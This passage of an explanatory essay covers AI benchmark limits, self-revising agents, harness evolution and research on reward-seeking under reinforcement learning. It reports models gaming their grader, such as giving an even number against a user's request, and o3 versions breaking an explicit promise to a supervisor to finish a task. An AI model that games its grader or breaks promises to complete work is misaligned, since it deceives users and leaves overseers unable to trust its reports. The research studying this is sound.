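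This ability is different from skill at the grid puzzles. ARC Prize lists a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, at 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.82 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Part of the difference may come from the harness, but anyone who took the puzzle scores as a measure of general reasoning would have badly overestimated how well these models handle a new game.

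It is unknown how much the leading models had practised on imitations of the benchmark's games, because the foundation can control the harness but can't inspect a company's training data. Zeng and colleagues note that no model whose training data ended before the benchmark's release had scored above about 30 per cent in the basic harness. Later models could have learned from the public games and the many published replays, but they are also better models, so the timing is weak evidence that practice raised their scores. Astra also won 19 of 21 games on DiG-bench without a special harness, in a format that looks nothing like ARC's coloured grids, which counts against the explanation that it had only learned ARC-style games.

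ARC Prize itself says the benchmark is limited because its games are deterministic and their rules and goals are closed-ended. In a deterministic game, one observation can establish a rule, and Schema's check against past moves depends on this. In a world with wind or slippery floors, even a correct program would make wrong predictions, and the harness would keep stopping for errors caused by chance. Sticky actions, which revealed the Brute's reliance on determinism in Atari, would be informative here too. If people also played with sticky actions, evaluators could see how much of the models' lead over them depends on determinism.

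Closed goals are the more serious limit for developmental AI. The designers wrote a winning condition for each level, and the player has to discover it. This is much harder than reading the goal from a prompt, but the goal already exists, and the player gets a clear signal on reaching it. A robot left to develop on its own would often get no such signal and would have to decide what was worth achieving.

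The machine's performance is also expensive. The adapter run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $342 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Prices may fall quickly, but for now the models need a lot of expensive reasoning to keep their action counts low.

The foundation said at the launch, and again in September, that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, the new test targets an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. Such tasks will be harder to score because there is no existing answer to compare a new idea with, whereas a program can count the moves a player takes to reach a winning position that the designers specified.

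## Language-model agents trained and tuned against automatic graders

AI companies train language models with a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses automatic graders much like the program that scores ARC-AGI-3 games. The model makes several attempts at a task whose result a program can check, such as repairing faulty code. The grader tests each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers repeat this over many kinds of task, hoping the model will also do well on tasks it never practised.

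Some agents continue to learn after training ends and their weights stop changing. They keep notes on past attempts, write instructions for themselves (known as skills), or edit their own harness. This is a present-day form of learning by development, but it fits the closed-skull rule awkwardly because the agent rewrites part of its own internals, even though people leave them alone. Finding out whether the revisions make the agent more competent requires testing it on tasks that played no part in them.

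### Learning from failure alone

In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that their language model had already failed in all three attempts. Each agent started with no notes or skills. After each further failure, it studied the record of its attempt and revised its memory, skills or harness. It never saw a score or a correct answer, and it could not learn from its occasional successes.

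The researchers ran ten language models in three existing systems, one for each thing an agent can revise. The tasks were household chores in a simulated home, long jobs with software tools, online shopping and web navigation. After each revision, the agent retried the task it had just failed. At intervals, the researchers also froze the agent and tested it on a fixed set of held-out tasks.

Agents repaired some of their failures, but their scores on held-out tasks rose little and sometimes fell. With one system, a larger model recovered more of the household tasks than a smaller one, but its held-out score still fell. Zhao and colleagues gave three of the models more experience by extending the household series to 800 tasks, and found the same pattern.

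Even the repairs may be partly due to luck. An agent with a one-in-five chance of completing a task will fail four times in a row 41 per cent of the time, and it will still have a one-in-five chance on the fifth attempt even if it has learned nothing. The recovery rate counts every successful retry, so it includes these lucky successes.

To find out what went wrong, Zhao and colleagues read the agents' revisions by hand. When Qwen3.5-27B revised its harness after household tasks, it misidentified the cause of the failure in 38.6 per cent of revisions, and in 29.9 per cent it treated something that had contributed to the failure as good practice. The figures for the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol were 31.0 and 21.2 per cent. Agents also turned sound observations into rules that were too broad. One agent noticed that it needed to go back before starting a new search, but recorded that it should always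 go back from a results page.

Bad lessons were only part of the problem. In five combinations of model and environment, the researchers deleted every lesson they could not verify. After that, the agents succeeded on slightly more of the tasks they had previously failed, but in four of the five combinations their final held-out scores were no higher than with no lessons. The correct lessons were specific to particular steps of the original task. Similarly, the pushing robot could correctly note that the fourth target needs a longer push, but this would not help it with the eleventh.

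Agents that learned from successes improved more on held-out tasks. Telling agents the grader's verdict, or letting them investigate a failure, helped much less. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a success shows how useful actions fit together into a complete procedure, whereas a failure shows what went wrong. Their main experiment is a severe test of self-revision, because most agents in practical use have some successes to learn from.

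### An evolved harness on new tasks

In automatic harness evolution, a language model reads the records and scores of many attempts, proposes changes to the harness, tests them and repeats. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found two faults in earlier evaluations of this method. Earlier studies tested the finished harness on the same tasks they had used to improve it. They also didn't check whether the agent would have done as well by using the same amount of computing to make more attempts.

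Wang and colleagues made both comparisons on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. With test results available as feedback, agents that kept the original harness and revised their answers solved 87.1 per cent of the tasks within five attempts, compared with 82.0 per cent for five independent attempts and 79.0 per cent for five rounds of harness evolution. Repeated attempts could therefore provide any gain from harness evolution while using fewer resources.

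They then divided the tasks, using 45 to evolve the harness, 10 to choose the best version and 34 to test it. The table compares the percentage of single attempts that succeeded under this split with the percentage when they evolved and tested the harness on all 89 tasks.

| Model | All 89 tasks, original harness | All 89 tasks, evolved harness | Held-out tasks, original harness | Held-out tasks, evolved harness |
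|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.9 | 73.0 | 63.3 | 64.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.9 | 78.6 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56.9 | 57.4 | 54.4 | 53.0 |
| Average | 67.6 | 69.7 | 63.2 | 63.2 |

The table supports a milder conclusion than Wang and colleagues' claim that the method overfits severely. The average gain was only 2.1 points on the tasks used for the search, so there was little improvement to lose on new ones. The held-out result is also imprecise. Each model made two attempts at each of 34 tasks, and the changes for Claude and GPT-5.4 mini amount to about one success more or less in 68 attempts. Across all three models, the standard error of the average change could be nearly 5 points, so the test could have missed a real gain of several points.

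Wang and colleagues point out that Terminal-Bench may also be a poor place to look for gains, because a model can solve most of the tasks within its ability with little more than a command line. They got better results with the public ARC-AGI-3 games, whose scores had already proved very sensitive to the harness. Letting the agent rewrite its own memory, tools and skills while it played raised Claude Opus 4.8's average from 43.3 to 77.5 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. Memory alone accounted for less than half of each gain. The agents also wrote small programs, including one that compares successive pictures and one that marks routes.

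This is evidence of learning within a game. The agent had up to 2,000 actions in each game and revised its harness for that one alone, so the result doesn't show whether a harness developed in one game would help in the next.

### DarwinX and three more tasks

A month later, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) at Salesforce reported gains on tasks not used in the search. *DarwinX* describes a method that keeps a population of harnesses, including those that lose, because a losing version may be the only one that can solve a particular task. The method can also merge versions with different strengths.

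A new version has to earn its place. For each task t, let Δ_t be the new version's success rate minus its parent's. The method adds up all the changes, and separately adds up the losses:

- gain g = sum of Δ_t over all tasks
- loss R = sum of −Δ_t over the tasks that got worse

The method accepts a version if g is above zero and R is no greater than a small allowance, δ. Suppose the parent and the new version each attempt three tasks three times. The parent succeeds 3, 2 and 0 times, and the new version succeeds 3, 1 and 2 times. The success rates change by 0, −1/3 and +2/3, so the gain g and the loss R are both 1/3. The method accepts this version if δ is 0.5 and rejects it if δ is 0.2. Because one lucky attempt can change a task's success rate by 1/3, the method tests accepted versions again before building on them.

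Zhang and colleagues evolved a harness for Claude Opus 4.8 on 94 tasks from the TerminalWorld benchmark. They then froze the harness and gave it one attempt at each of 41 held-out tasks from the same benchmark. The success rate rose by 7.3 percentage points to 68.3 per cent, or from 25 tasks to 28.

Three tasks are too few to establish an improvement. If the new harness made no difference, any task whose result changed would be equally likely to get better or worse. Even if only three tasks changed, all three would improve by chance one time in eight. If more than three changed, a net gain of three or more would be even more likely. Measuring a gain of this size with a standard error half as large would take about 340 tasks, assuming one independent attempt per task with each harness.

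The 7.3 points therefore do not contradict Wang and colleagues' average of zero. A true gain of a few points would fit both results, and the two teams also used different models and search methods.

The evidence for DarwinX is stronger on other benchmarks. On WebArena-Infinity, a benchmark of web tasks, the team evolved a harness on artificial requests and tested it on real ones. In audited results, success rose from 43.5 to 93.0 per cent, far too large a rise to be due to chance on a test of any reasonable size. But an agent can still learn how a particular website works from artificial requests, so a test on websites not used in the search would be more informative. Zhang and colleagues also report that their Terminal-Bench harness, unchanged, improved results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs.

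They conclude that the agents evolve general competence. Their results suggest that some improvements carry over to new computer tasks, but by Kapoor and colleagues' rule, a claim about general competence would need held-out tasks from whole domains that the search never used.

### Whatever works on every task

Held-out tasks from another website or programming language would still be scored by a grader, as the training tasks are. An agent that is good at working out what graders check could do well on all of them.

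*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about the grader. The paper gives a simple example from a model in training, chosen for its clarity. The user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the request revealed that the grader would reward an even one, and the model gave an even number.

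Varied training, as in XLand, favours habits that raise scores on every task, such as reading instructions carefully and checking one's work. Guessing what the grader will reward also raises scores on every task. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a small mathematical model, hypothesized that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

The habits a model starts with matter too. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, how common a pattern of thought becomes through training depends on both its initial probability and the extent to which the pattern leads to behaviour that gets it selected.

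In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and co-workers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which presents a formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait, such as reward-seeking, more or less common. The researchers have tested it on several training set-ups and models.

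An equation from a separate paper, *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), helps to explain why variety could favour reward-seeking. That paper studies how a model's range of strategies can collapse during RLVR. Let π_i be the probability that the model makes attempt i at a given task. After one step of training,

change in π_i = η × π_i × f_i + noise

where η is the size of the step. The quantity f_i averages over all the training tasks. Leaving out a correction factor, each task contributes

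Σ_j π_j × K_ij × A_j

Here π_j is the probability of attempt j at that training task, A_j measures how well the attempt scored relative to others, and K_ij measures how much learning from attempt j changes the probability of attempt i. A narrow skill has a large K only for tasks of its own kind, so it gains little from training on other tasks, while a strategy that works everywhere can gain from every task.

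An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a model can solve a certain kind of coding task with a skill specific to that kind, or by working out what the grader checks. At first it is a thousand times likelier to use the skill. Both approaches always earn full reward, and each step of training that strengthens an approach multiplies its weight by 1.01. Training lasts 1,000 steps, divided equally among N kinds of task. The skill grows only during the steps on its own kind, while the grader strategy grows during all of them:

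odds of the grader strategy against the skill = 1/1,000 × 1.01^(1,000 − 1,000/N)

| Kinds of task in training | Attempts that use the grader strategy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 5 | 74% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 100 | 95% |

Total training is the same in every row, so variety helps the grader strategy here by leaving each narrow skill with less practice. The effect levels off because the odds can't grow by more than a factor of about 21,000 in 1,000 steps. In *Physics of RL*, by contrast, enough extra variety can make up for a lower starting probability. How far variety can promote a rare strategy evidently depends on the assumptions in the model of training.

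A reader of *Physics of RL* raised the more basic objection that arithmetic also works across many environments but isn't reward-seeking. The invented example supports this objection, because replacing "working out what the grader checks" with "testing the code carefully" would give exactly the same table. The calculation doesn't depend on why a strategy earns reward, so varied environments favour general strategies, including general competence.

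Faulty graders can favor the grader strategy over careful testing. Suppose both strategies gain equally from every step in which the grader rewards good work. Their relative odds then stay the same, however varied the tasks are. If the grader is faulty in 100 of the 1,000 steps, and in those steps rewards only attempts that exploit the fault, the odds of the grader strategy against careful testing rise by a factor of 2.7. If those odds started at 1 to 1,000, it would take about 700 faulty steps for the two strategies to become equally likely. On these assumptions, varied tasks make both strategies common, and the quality of the graders determines which is more common.

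### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

A competent model and a reward-seeking one behave alike when the grader rewards what the developers intended. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

The researchers trained each model further on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, memos and style guides, that described what its grader and other authorities preferred. The documents did not describe how AI models behave, so the model could not simply copy a described behaviour. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been easier, but a capable model may recognise the statement as a test. In one trial, a model chose the users' preference because it thought graders would reward this choice.

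The researchers' first attempts described only one authority and failed. They had trained a test model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European law favored a certain style of code. The model reasoned that the leadership must want to comply with the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that starts writing what its grader favors may have concluded that users want it too.

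The final method therefore sets two authorities against each other:

1. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers a feature f, such as double quotation marks, and the users prefer the opposite.
2. Train another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same coding tasks and record how often each uses f.

If R₁ and R₂ are the two rates, then

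gap = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The logarithms keep changes visible even when a feature is already very common or very rare. To check the method, the researchers applied it to three models, one trained to please the grader, one the users and one the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified the authority each model had been trained to please.

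They then used it on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so these versions differ from the o3 released to the public. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more on average. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities.

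In another experiment, which tested honesty, the model could complete its task only by breaking an explicit promise to its supervisor. One set of documents stated that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set stated the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
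|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Changing the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 for the later version and about 2 for the earlier one. Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts, so chance can't explain the difference. However, both sets of documents also reduced the earlier version's rate well below its rate without them, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent in general. They also can't rule out that an unnoticed difference in the documents favoured one authority.

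The finding may not apply to every model trained this way. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RLVR. The effect did not appear. Olmo 3 differs from the original model in many ways, including its training tasks, so the failed replication doesn't show why the results differed, but it is evidence against the idea that any amount of RLVR produces reward-seeking.

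When reward-seeking develops, it is harder to correct than most shortcuts. Moving the coin in a few training levels helped the CoinRun agents because those levels rewarded going to the coin rather than just running right. No training task can similarly favor some other goal over the grader's approval, because the grader's verdict is the reward. Developers can repair a faulty grader, but a model that correctly predicts the repaired grader's verdict will still earn full reward.

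As with the pushing robot's camera program, held-out tasks scored by the same grader won't reveal the problem. It would appear in work that has no grader or where the grader can't measure what matters, and that includes much of the work people want from agents.

### The same index, different work

People can judge such work themselves. Suppose two models are tied on an index of benchmark scores. A company gives both models some of its own past assignments, and its staff grade the results by hand against the standard they expect of a colleague. One model averages 80 per cent and the other 60.

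If there were enough assignments to rule out luck, the second model would have the larger gap on this company's kind of work. The index would not have shown this difference, which matters to anyone choosing between the two.

The grades alone would not explain the difference. The second model might have fitted benchmark tasks more closely in training, or the first might be better at writing and judgement, which the index might hardly measure. In the second case, the index would be incomplete, but neither model would have overfitted to it. The staff would also judge the work by their own standards, so another employer might find a smaller difference or the opposite order.

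Grading with a language model would be faster than human grading, but people would still have to check a sample of the work themselves, because a reward-seeking model could optimize for that grader's scores too.
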